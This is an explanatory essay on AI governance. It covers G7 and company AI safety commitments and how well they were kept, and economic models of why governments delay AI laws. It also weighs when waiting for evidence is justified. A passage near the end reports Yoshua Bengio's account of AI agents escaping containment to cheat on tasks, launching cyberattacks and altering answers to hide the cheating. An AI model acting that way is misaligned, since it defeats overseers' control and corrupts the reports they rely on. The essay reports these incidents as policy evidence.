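The host also matters a great deal. Canada's two summits account for about two-thirds of the AI commitments in the table. After the first, the leaders made almost no promises about AI for four years, until ChatGPT's release put the subject back on the agenda.

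The content of the commitments changed even more than their number. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 commitments in 2018 (88%) dealt with risks, compared with eight of 47 (17%) in 2025. Kraus notes that the word "safety" does not appear in the 2025 statement. He attributes the shift partly to the Trump administration, but Trump was president and Canada was the host in both years, so neither can be the whole explanation. Kraus also points to industry lobbying, competition with China and the growing evidence that AI makes money, and there was much less money at stake in 2018.

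The percentages probably exaggerate the fall. Kirton's list for 2018 includes promises to train workers, involve more women in AI and help small firms use it, and he must have counted most of these as risk commitments to reach 21. He also counts one promise to support women, underrepresented populations and marginalised people in AI as three. None of the 2018 commitments concerned catastrophe. The G7 record is therefore evidence that leaders lost interest in the harms of AI in general, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI.

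A better example for frontier AI is the Hiroshima process, which the G7 started in 2023 and used to produce its voluntary code for developers. In May 2026, G7 officials updated the framework that companies use to report on how they follow the code. A month later the G7 leaders met at Évian in France, and their texts did not mention the process, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

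### High compliance with small promises

Unlike the AI summits, the G7 has an outside body that checks on its promises every year. The G7 Research Group selects some of them and scores each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or acting against the promise. It then averages the scores and converts them to a percentage, with −1 becoming 0% and +1 becoming 100%, so a government that has only started gets 50%. For example, the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave six of the eight members (the EU counts as one) +1 for supporting AI in small firms and the other two 0, for an average of +0.75, or 88%.

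Kirton reports that G7 governments' average compliance with their AI promises is 92%, compared with 78% for promises on all subjects since the G7 began. He concludes that governments go on to do at home what their leaders promise together. The 92% figure covers only four of the 57 AI promises the leaders made between 2018 and 2024.

High compliance may show only that the promises asked for little. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to scholars who had noticed that states usually comply with treaties and inferred that enforcement hardly matters. They argued that states tend to sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. In the same way, almost everyone would obey a speed limit of 300 kilometres an hour, but it would make nobody safer. A more important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves states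 from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat, so they are more likely to need some way of punishing those that do.

One can test this on the AI promises the G7 Research Group assessed. The last three promises come from the 2025 statement on AI, which van Nieuwstadt and Goheen scored in June 2026.

| Year | What the leaders promised | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
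| 2018 | Promote workforce development and reskilling | 75% |
| 2019 | "Continue to explore ways" to advance work on AI and share research | 100% |
| 2021 | "Aim to rally" partners around a common approach before a conference | 94% |
| 2023 | Have ministers set up talks on generative AI by the end of the year | 100% |
| 2025 | Work with developing countries to close digital divides | 94% |
| 2025 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% |
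| 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% |

The promises fit the argument well. A promise to continue to explore something would be hard to break. The 2023 promise, unlike most, had a deadline, but only for holding discussions. The promise of reskilling programmes for workers scored lowest. Two of the 2025 promises may cost a lot, but they are still shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because governments already wanted small firms and power grids to use AI. None of the seven promises committed a government to restraining an AI company.

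The analysts do give low scores, and in the same 2025 round a vaguer promise again did better than a more specific one. A promise to take "actions that support biological diversity" scored 100%, while a promise to draw up a roadmap with minimum criteria for critical minerals markets scored 31%.

So the 92% gives almost no information about whether governments would keep a demanding promise on AI safety, since they have not made one at the G7. Small promises may lead to larger ones, as seemed to happen between Bletchley and Seoul, but the G7's AI promises did not become more demanding in the same way.

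### What companies did with their promises

The companies promised more than the governments did. At Seoul, sixteen of them, later twenty, agreed to publish frameworks on how they would measure the risks of their frontier models and which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their thresholds, the UK government reported. Keeping that promise could mean giving up a leading product. The frameworks were due before the Paris summit in February 2025.

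According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty companies still had not published a frontier safety policy in November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The other twelve companies had published theirs, a better result than governments achieved with their own thresholds.

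*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that adopted all the best practices already found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could have done much better without inventing anything new.

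The companies were weakest on the points that matter most for holding them to their word. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. For major steps such as pausing development, most wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate". Several measured their own risk relative to competitors, so if all of them lowered their standards together, none would be in breach. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. How much the promise not to deploy a dangerous model limits a company depends on thresholds that the company sets for itself.

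The study covers what companies wrote, and they may do more or less than that. The documents have gained some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The possible fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

The promises that companies made to the White House from July 2023 onward had a similar outcome. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each of the sixteen signatories had kept its promises by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which joined a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%.

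The scores on individual questions are more informative than the average. As with the G7, the signatories did best on the promises that were easiest to keep. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy. Fourteen got full marks on labelling AI-made sound and images, but many of them only because they made no models that produce either.

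Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, so a zero can mean that a firm did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Firms have good reasons to keep security measures private. But the White House had no way to monitor the promises, so outsiders had nothing else to count. The companies had said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, and Congress has not yet passed such a law.

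Some promises ran out. In 2024, leading AI companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to limit AI's risks to elections. Kraus reports that it expired at the end of that year and that nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it.

### What the summits left behind

The summits did produce more than promises. Velasco and colleagues credit them with national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, and with the International AI Safety Report. Both have outlasted the Seoul thresholds, probably because each had staff whose job was to continue the work.

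The British institute grew out of a taskforce the government had funded before Bletchley, so the summit deserves only part of the credit for it. After the Paris summit, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, and the institute announced it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus counts this as a retreat from an earlier pledge to study bias and misinformation. For catastrophic risks it may be an advance, since it leaves the institute more time for the dangers in cybersecurity and biology that most worried governments at Bletchley.

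The American institute changed more. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also tasked it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. But it kept testing models, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, in addition to its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

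The institute's position became less certain the following month. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives the institute's parent agency only a consultative role. It is unclear whether the government will connect this access to the institute's tests or run the two separately. Either way, the institute still cannot require a test.

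The institutes also formed an international network in 2024, with institutes from nine countries and the EU. China is not a member, which limits what the network can do about risks that cross borders.

The safety report has continued more steadily. In Paris, the organisers "pushed the Report into one of many side events", as Wildeford complains in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. But work on it continued, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out in the month of the New Delhi summit. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants at a July 2026 meeting of policy specialists saw international forums converging on a common view of AI's risks, and partly credited this report and a newer one from a UN panel. The 2026 edition also cites research on whether companies kept their promises to the White House and how good their safety frameworks are. No government or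 company has to respond to the report, but the next summit host can use it to look up what happened to the promises.

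## Why a government that wants to regulate keeps postponing it

A government can sincerely want an AI law and still keep putting it off at home. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means planning to do something later and preferring not to when the time comes. It can happen without anyone lying or changing their mind about what the law is worth. Weak follow-up between summits made it easy for governments to drop promises, but it does not explain why a sincere government would delay.

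### Plans that everyone can see through

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagined a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will never build dams there, because people who believe the announcement will build their houses somewhere else. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them is worth the money. People can work this out in advance, so unless a law forbids building there, they build despite the announcement and the government ends up paying for dams.

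Officials in this government weigh the whole future each time they decide, so the failure is, as Kydland and Prescott write, "not due to myopia". The officials do what is best given what has already happened, and everyone else plans around that.

The start date of an AI law can fail in the same way. If companies expect a postponement, they have little reason to hire compliance staff or document their models. When the date arrives, few of them are ready and enforcement would cause disruption, so even officials who care about the future may decide to postpone. The companies' expectation of a delay therefore helps cause it. Some firms will prepare anyway, because they may be fined if they are not ready and the law takes effect on time. The more firms prepare, the weaker the case for postponing becomes.

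### The arithmetic of procrastination

Other models assume that people do not weigh the future properly. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Almost everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but on 1 April most people would put the work off, even though they would then have to work an extra hour.

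O'Donoghue and Rabin explain this by present bias, which means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now over all that fall later. In its simplest form:

perceived cost = cost now + β × (sum of all later costs)

Here β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1, and a person with a β of 1 has no present bias. The full formula also includes ordinary discounting, in which each further year counts for slightly less, but O'Donoghue and Rabin leave this out of their examples. Suppose β is 0.5. In February both dates are in the future, so the work feels like 3.5 hours on the earlier date and 4 on the later one, and the person prefers the earlier date. On 1 April the work feels like 7 hours if done that day but still 4 if done on the later date, so the person puts it off.

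Now suppose that passing an AI law places a burden of 10 units on a government that year, in political effort and lost goodwill from industry, and that each year without the law adds 4 units of later harm. β is again 0.5.

| Years the government waits | Full cost | Cost as it looks today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 22 | 11 |

Acting now costs 10, while waiting a year seems to cost 0.5 × (10 + 4) = 7, so the government waits. Next year it faces the same choice and waits again. A government with a β of 1 would compare 10 with 14 and act at once.

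How long the delay lasts depends on whether the government can predict its own behaviour. A follow-up paper, *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000), uses the idea of a "maximum tolerable delay", the longest wait that still looks better than acting today. Here it is two years, because 0.5 × (10 + 4k) stays below 10 only for k up to 2. A government that foresees its own behaviour will wait two years at most, because it knows that if it missed its last tolerable chance, it would not act for another three years, which looks worse (11) than acting now (10).

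A government that always believes it will regulate next year never does. Each delay looks sensible, but after ten years the government has let 40 units of harm build up to avoid a cost of 10 units.

Officials can delay endlessly even if they partly recognise their bias toward the present. Suppose they think that their β will be 0.6 from next year, when it will really still be 0.5. A government with a β of 0.6 would tolerate one year's delay but not two, since two years would look like 10.8. The officials therefore expect to pass the law within two years. They can tolerate that, so they wait, and they repeat this reasoning every year. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any degree of this overconfidence, however small, there is some situation in which a person procrastinates for ever.

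The bias has to be fairly strong to cause delay. With these costs, a government whose β is above about 0.71 acts at once. If a law cost only 3 and prevented the same 4 of harm a year, even the government with a β of 0.5 would pass it immediately, because waiting would seem to cost 3.5.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a person may skip a worthwhile task because she plans to do a more ambitious one, which she then never does. Similarly, legislators who could pass a narrow duty to report serious incidents might hold out for a comprehensive AI law. People can even procrastinate more on important goals than on trivial ones, because they make more ambitious plans for important goals. A government may therefore delay AI regulation even when the stakes are high.

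### Pass now, start later

In the example, the whole cost falls in the year the law passes. With many laws, though, most of the cost comes when companies have to start complying, so a government can pass the law now and set a start date a year away. If nearly all of the cost falls on the start date, passing the law seems to cost about 7, no more than waiting does, and the politicians can say that they have acted. When the date comes, they must choose between a cost of 10 now and what looks like 7 for another year's delay, so they are tempted to postpone it. Colorado's AI law and the EU's high-risk duties both gave companies well over a year to prepare, and legislators postponed both.

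Companies need time to prepare, so a long lead time doesn't prove present bias. A written date also has an advantage over an intention to legislate some day, because postponing requires someone to change it. If the harm to the government from changing the date, in votes, time and embarrassment, is 3 or more, postponing no longer looks better than acting. A commitment device is an arrangement made now that makes abandoning a plan later more harmful to whoever made it.

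But only people who expect to be tempted would want such a device. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that someone who is naive about her future behaviour never worries that tomorrow she might choose something she dislikes today. So the governments most likely to procrastinate for ever would see the least need to bind themselves. A person who keeps breaking her own plans may eventually notice, but O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that people learn this slowly and don't apply the lesson to other tasks. Governments probably learn even more slowly, because a new minister can arrive confident that the work will get done next year.

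### If the harm grows

Nobody knows the yearly harm from having no frontier AI law, and it is unlikely to stay constant as models improve. Growing harm can end the procrastination. If the harm starts at 4 and rises by 2 a year, even the naive government waits only three years, during which the harm adds up to 18. In the fourth year, waiting would add another 10, and it no longer looks better than regulating.

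The effort of passing the law may grow as well, since an industry that earns more has more to defend. If that effort also rises by 2 a year, waiting always looks better by 2, and the naive government never acts. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an everyday example of a sacrifice that grows with delay. Someone must skip one of four Saturday films to write a report, and each week's film is better than the last. With a β of 0.5, a person who keeps expecting to write it the following week misses the best film. A person who foresees these delays writes the report on the second Saturday.

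Growing harm can also push officials to act only if they can see it. If the danger is a small yearly chance of a catastrophe, an average yearly harm of 4 may mean a 1% chance of losing 400. Officials will see no harm in most years, even if the chance is rising, and may conclude that they overestimated the danger. Waiting to learn more is a separate and sometimes good reason for delay, but a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about how likely one is.

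### Why politicians favour the present

In a government, β reflects incentives more than willpower, because the minister who suffers politically for passing a law has often left office before its benefits arrive. According to O'Donoghue and Rabin, the economists Phelps and Pollak first developed the formula to describe successive generations rather than personal procrastination, so it also suits successive governments, which have a similar relationship. *Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014) quotes Yoshihiko Noda, who as Japan's prime minister told the United Nations in 2012 that parliamentary democracy does not guarantee that future generations are properly represented, and so encourages politicians to put problems off.

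Voters could correct this by rewarding politicians who prevent disasters. To test whether they do, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines data on federal spending, disaster damage and election results for America's 3,141 counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compares each county with itself at other elections and removes national swings, so a county that always favours one party does not distort the result.

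Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no measurable effect on the vote. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in all. These are averages, and the next dollar might save less if the government had already funded the best projects. Between 1985 and 2004, federal spending averaged $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

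Despite the paper's title, who received the money probably mattered more than voters' short-sightedness. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. If voters cared mostly about the recent past, relief in the year before an election should have had a larger effect than relief over three years, but the two effects were about the same. Preparedness projects won no votes even when a president started and finished them within one term, so the problem was not only that successors got the credit. A frontier AI law pays nobody directly, so it would probably win few votes even if its benefits came quickly. For a politician, the result is much the same as present bias, since prevention has a cost now and wins no votes.

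In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute that voters are indifferent to prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would do the reverse. The respondents also rated an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Extra spending on prevention improved the governor's ratings 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief. Survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, but Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82% of the disaster preparedness measures that state legislatures put to them at general elections, compared with a usual rate of 75% for such referendums. There were only eleven preparedness measures, however, and some came soon after a disaster.

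Both studies can be right, because the survey told people what the governor had done, whereas real voters rarely hear about a flood that a dam prevented. Gilens and colleagues suspect that prevention gets too little publicity, and they cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians may also underestimate how much voters care about AI safety, given the strong support for safety standards in the Quinnipiac poll. If so, better information might reduce politicians' present bias. That bias would be harder to change if voters simply cared more about money in hand.

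### When the fight is over who pays

A government is also made up of many people, and some of its delays have little to do with impatience. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) asked why countries keep running budget deficits that everyone knows they must end. In their model, the delay comes from a contest over who will bear the cost of ending them. They reject the idea that politicians irrationally wait until things get bad enough, because it implies that some countries are more irrational than others.

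Two groups want the deficit to end, but whichever gives in first must pay the larger share of the new taxes. Waiting hurts both, for instance through inflation, and neither knows how much it hurts the other. So each holds out as long as the chance that the other will give in is worth another period of damage. Biologists call this a war of attrition, a term they use for animals that fight over a prize until one leaves.

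Suppose, with the numbers from the procrastination example but no present bias, that two industries must share the cost of 10. The loser pays 8 and the winner 2, and each year of delay costs each of them 2. Giving in now costs 8. Holding out for a year costs 2 and may save 6, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the other side will give in is above one in three. If the loser paid only 6 and the winner 4, holding out could save no more than the 2 it costs, so neither side would gain by waiting. This matches one of Alesina and Drazen's main results, that a more unequal division of the burden leads to a longer expected delay.

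After the First World War, politicians in France, Germany and Italy agreed that deficits had to fall, but parties of the right wanted indirect taxes and flat-rate income taxes, while parties of the left wanted levies on capital and higher rates for the rich. The French programme that succeeded in 1926 was quite similar to one from 1924. In Britain, where the Conservatives were dominant, the government settled the matter quickly and in favour of its own supporters.

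An AI law can place its duties on the companies that build models or on the many businesses that use them, so both groups might want a law and still block each other's version. But Alesina and Drazen's model fits AI badly in one respect, because they assume that waiting hurts everyone and that this eventually makes one side give in. A company that faces no compliance costs until the law starts may be content to wait while the public bears the risk. Unless delay hurts the company in some other way, such as by leaving it to deal with differing local laws, it has no reason to concede. Colorado's experience looks more like this one-sided contest, since after two delays the law's supporters had lost most of its main duties.

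Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, used the war-of-attrition model to study reforms in a large number of countries. They found that governments were more likely to bring deficits or inflation under control in a crisis, when they had just taken office, and when they were strong, for example with one party holding a large majority. These findings fit a contest that ends when one side wins power. They also fit present bias, because a new government has more years in which to benefit from what it does. But the British government elected in 2024 was new and had a large majority, and it still put off its promised AI law, so these advantages are not enough by themselves.

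### Governments that paid early

Democracies sometimes accept a large cost now for a benefit decades later. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs, 2008) compares how the United States and Britain reformed public pensions before their populations aged. In 1977 Congress and President Carter passed what was then the largest peacetime tax increase in US history. It took more than 0.4% of GDP a year in the first four years, and forecasters expected it to pay for constant benefits until 2029 without raising the contribution burden again. In 1983, under President Reagan, Congress raised taxes again and cut some benefits, which was supposed to keep the system solvent until 2060.

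Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain also cut future pensions deeply in 1986, but it postponed most of the pain. The cuts to the earnings-related pension would not take full effect until 2010. Fear of voters alone would not explain why Thatcher delayed more than Carter and Reagan did, because she had a huge majority and a divided opposition, while neither of them could count on being re-elected.

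Jacobs focuses on organised groups, such as unions and employers, which follow the long-term effects of policy much more closely than most voters do. A group with a long-term problem would rather push it onto someone else than pay to solve it. In Britain, power was concentrated in the cabinet, so the government's allies could shift the burden onto future pensioners. In the United States, many groups could block a bill and none could easily escape the cost, so their best remaining option was to pay early. A strong government may act sooner, as Alesina and colleagues found, but it can also more easily make people outside its coalition pay.

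This is good evidence that electoral politics doesn't always produce delay. It is less encouraging for frontier AI, because unions, employers and pensioners all had an obvious interest in whether the pension system would have money. The possible victims of an AI catastrophe include nearly everyone, and they have no comparable organisation. Jacobs also chose cases in which politicians already had some protection from angry voters, so he explains what governments do with that protection but not how they get it.

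Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, later compared pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. In Boston's summary of the book, governments are most likely to make such investments under three conditions: politicians are reasonably safe from electoral punishment, political leaders broadly agree that the policy will bring long-term benefits, and organised groups find the investment acceptable given their other options. AI laws may come closest to meeting the first condition, since most Americans say they want safety standards. The companies that would bear the cost usually have a more attractive option, leaving the risk with the public. Political leaders also disagree about how large the danger is and whether a law written now would reduce it, and some may be postponing because they sincerely want better evidence.

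## When waiting for more evidence is justified

A government may be right to postpone an AI law so it can learn more. A law written too early can target the wrong danger or protect the companies that already lead the market, and it may be hard to repeal. Most people who make this case in detail are open to some regulation, and some would pass certain AI laws at once.

### The case against early rules

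Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took years to spread through the economy. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, rather than restrict who may build powerful models.

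One argument for waiting is that regulation fixes categories before anyone knows which ones matter. If a law labels all AI in insurance or hiring "high-risk", it treats software that reads scanned forms like software that decides who gets a job. China had a similar problem with timing. As Tech Policy Press recounts, its regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media, on 25 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, and the rules were soon inadequate. China had new rules on generative AI in force by August 2023, but a legislature that needs years to pass a bill would find it harder to correct such a mistake.

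Early rules may also entrench large firms, which can afford audits more easily than start-ups can. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop the next one. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks called this "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if licensing leaves only a few models, a flaw in one will affect every product built on it, much as worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

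This objection is strong against licences but weaker against duties that apply only to the most expensive models, since those duties would rarely cover a start-up. A rule also isn't bad just because a company wants it for selfish reasons.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson agreed with them that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought its dangers abnormal because even developers do not know them in advance. He thought this could justify barring companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a restriction based on predicted harm needs a stronger justification than one based on harm that has occurred, particularly when it falls on toolmakers and not on the people who misuse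 the tools. They also expect that powers to impose such restrictions would grow, because open models catch up with the best closed ones within months and a government would have to restrict more and more to keep up.

Their main historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that officials should always be able to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his software. Courts and the executive branch eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows that a government can badly misjudge a new technology. Because the restrictions were undone, it is less useful as evidence that early rules are permanent.

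Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose only safety laws they see as too aggressive. They reject the idea that governments must choose between regulation and innovation. They support mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers, which they think would help whatever AI turns out to be.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects and hardest to control once people have built a great deal around it. He gave the example of a British royal commission from the early days of motoring, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Planning for fewer cars would have been easy then, but the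 commission did not know what it needed to plan for.

The dilemma does not by itself support either early action or delay. Collingridge advised decision-makers to expect mistakes, and so to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse and watch for signs that they are wrong. This gives legislators a reason to avoid rules they could not easily amend.

The same advice applies to the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, after releasing it. Encryption controls could be repealed, but a law passed in 2028 could not retrieve a dangerous model released in 2027. A government that postpones a rule on open-weight releases to avoid making an irreversible decision may therefore be letting companies make one.

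### What a year of waiting is worth

The option value of waiting is what a government gains by postponing a costly decision until it knows more. Even a government with no present bias may find waiting worthwhile for this reason.

Suppose a rule costs 10, and there is an even chance that the danger it addresses is real. If the danger is real, it would cost 30 without the rule. The government can act now or wait a year. With probability *p*, research during that year shows whether the danger is real. If it is real, the harm occurs during the year with probability *h*.

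If research settles the question, the government pays for the rule only if the danger is real, which costs 5 on average. If research does not settle it, the government passes the rule anyway, because the expected harm without it (half of 30) is more than 10. So on average it spends 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) on the rule, which simplifies to 10 − 5*p*. The year without protection adds an expected loss of 0.5 × *h* × 30, or 15*h*. Together:

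cost of waiting = 10 − 5*p* + 15*h*

Acting now costs 10, so waiting is better only if 15*h* is less than 5*p*, or in other words if *h* is below *p*/3. (This assumes that the government would still need the rule after a disaster, because there could be another.)

| Chance that research gives an answer (*p*) | Chance that a real danger strikes (*h*) | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
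| 60% | 10% | 8.5 | Wait |
| 60% | 30% | 11.5 | Act |
| 20% | 10% | 10.5 | Act |
| 0% | 10% | 11.5 | Act |

Waiting is justified when evidence arrives quickly relative to harm. With these costs, waiting is better only if research is more than three times as likely to give an answer within the year as a real danger is to cause harm in that time. If nobody is gathering evidence, the chance of an answer, *p*, is zero, so waiting is never better, however small the chance of harm.

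The threshold depends on the size of the harm, the cost of the rule, and how easily the rule can be reversed. If the harm would cost 300 instead of 30, waiting is better only when *h* is below *p*/30. The threshold is just as low if the harm stays at 30 but the rule costs only 1, because putting off a cheap rule saves little. With the original harm of 30 and rule cost of 10, the government might be able to recover half the rule's cost by repealing it once research showed the danger to be imaginary. Acting early would then risk less money, and waiting would be better only if *h* were below *p*/6. So people who think early rules are hard to undo have a good reason to wait longer than people who think they are easy to repeal.

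Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the numbers. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but there are neither past cases nor a precise model for AI catastrophe. Forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. This is a serious problem for using the formula to decide whether a particular law should pass. But *p* is easier to judge than the other quantities, because a government can find out whether anyone is doing the research and when they expect results.

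The government also has to redo the calculation every year. If research has failed to settle the question for two years running, *p* was probably lower than officials thought. Meanwhile *h* may rise as models become more capable.

### The comparison with tobacco

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, are suspicious of governments and companies that ask for more evidence. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, companies promoted biased science and told the public there was not yet enough evidence to act.

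Calls to wait for more evidence before regulating AI resemble earlier arguments about tobacco and climate change. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Members of Congress made a similar argument in a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

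Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is biased toward making AI look safe. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Companies fund or employ many of the researchers who study AI. A technology can also work well until it fails badly. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch.

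One objection to comparing AI with past cases such as tobacco is that the danger from AI is less well established. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and doctors could count the deaths. There is no such count for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings proved right, and including false alarms would make waiting look wiser. Another difference is that tobacco firms denied their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of several AI companies say publicly that theirs could be.

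The argument for waiting for more evidence was stronger in early 2025 than it is now. In September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Governments now have more than theory to show that agents can act against instructions. But these incidents do not establish how likely a catastrophe is, whereas the evidence on smoking established how likely smokers were to get lung cancer.

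### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' most useful argument, which does not depend on the tobacco comparison, is that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive regulation but not process regulation, because process regulation is how a government gets the evidence. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation.

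They list 15 goals for such rules. One is a national institute to study AI risks. Nine concern what developers of frontier models must register or document:

- the existence of each model
- its intended uses and basic facts such as its size
- the developer's own risk assessments
- risk assessments by an independent third party
- plans to reduce risks to society
- monitoring after release
- security measures
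- computing power used
- procedures for shutting a system down

The other five goals are to give the authorities access to these documents and the public access to redacted versions, let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers, label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, and have incidents reported. Casper and colleagues then checked how many of the goals six countries and the EU had met by February 2025.

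| | Met | Partly met | Only proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Britain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Setting up an institute was the only goal that the United States, Britain and Canada had all met. No country let courts compare developers' documents. The table is out of date in places and gives an institute the same weight as a reporting duty. Still, it is awkward for governments that said they were waiting for evidence, because most of them had not required companies to hand over much of it.

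In the example above, a process rule raises *p*, the yearly chance of an answer. If a reporting duty costs 1 and raises *p* from 20% to 60%, the cost of waiting falls by 2. A government that is unsure about a strict law therefore has a good reason to pass a reporting law now, even if it decides to wait on the strict one.

Critics say that such duties would burden developers and lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of this work. They also say that reports will lead to stricter laws only if the information persuades policymakers. This seems right, though a company might still fear that a court or legislature will misread its documents. Lawyers already advise firms to be careful about recording dangers in writing, which is a reason to doubt that voluntary reporting will be enough.

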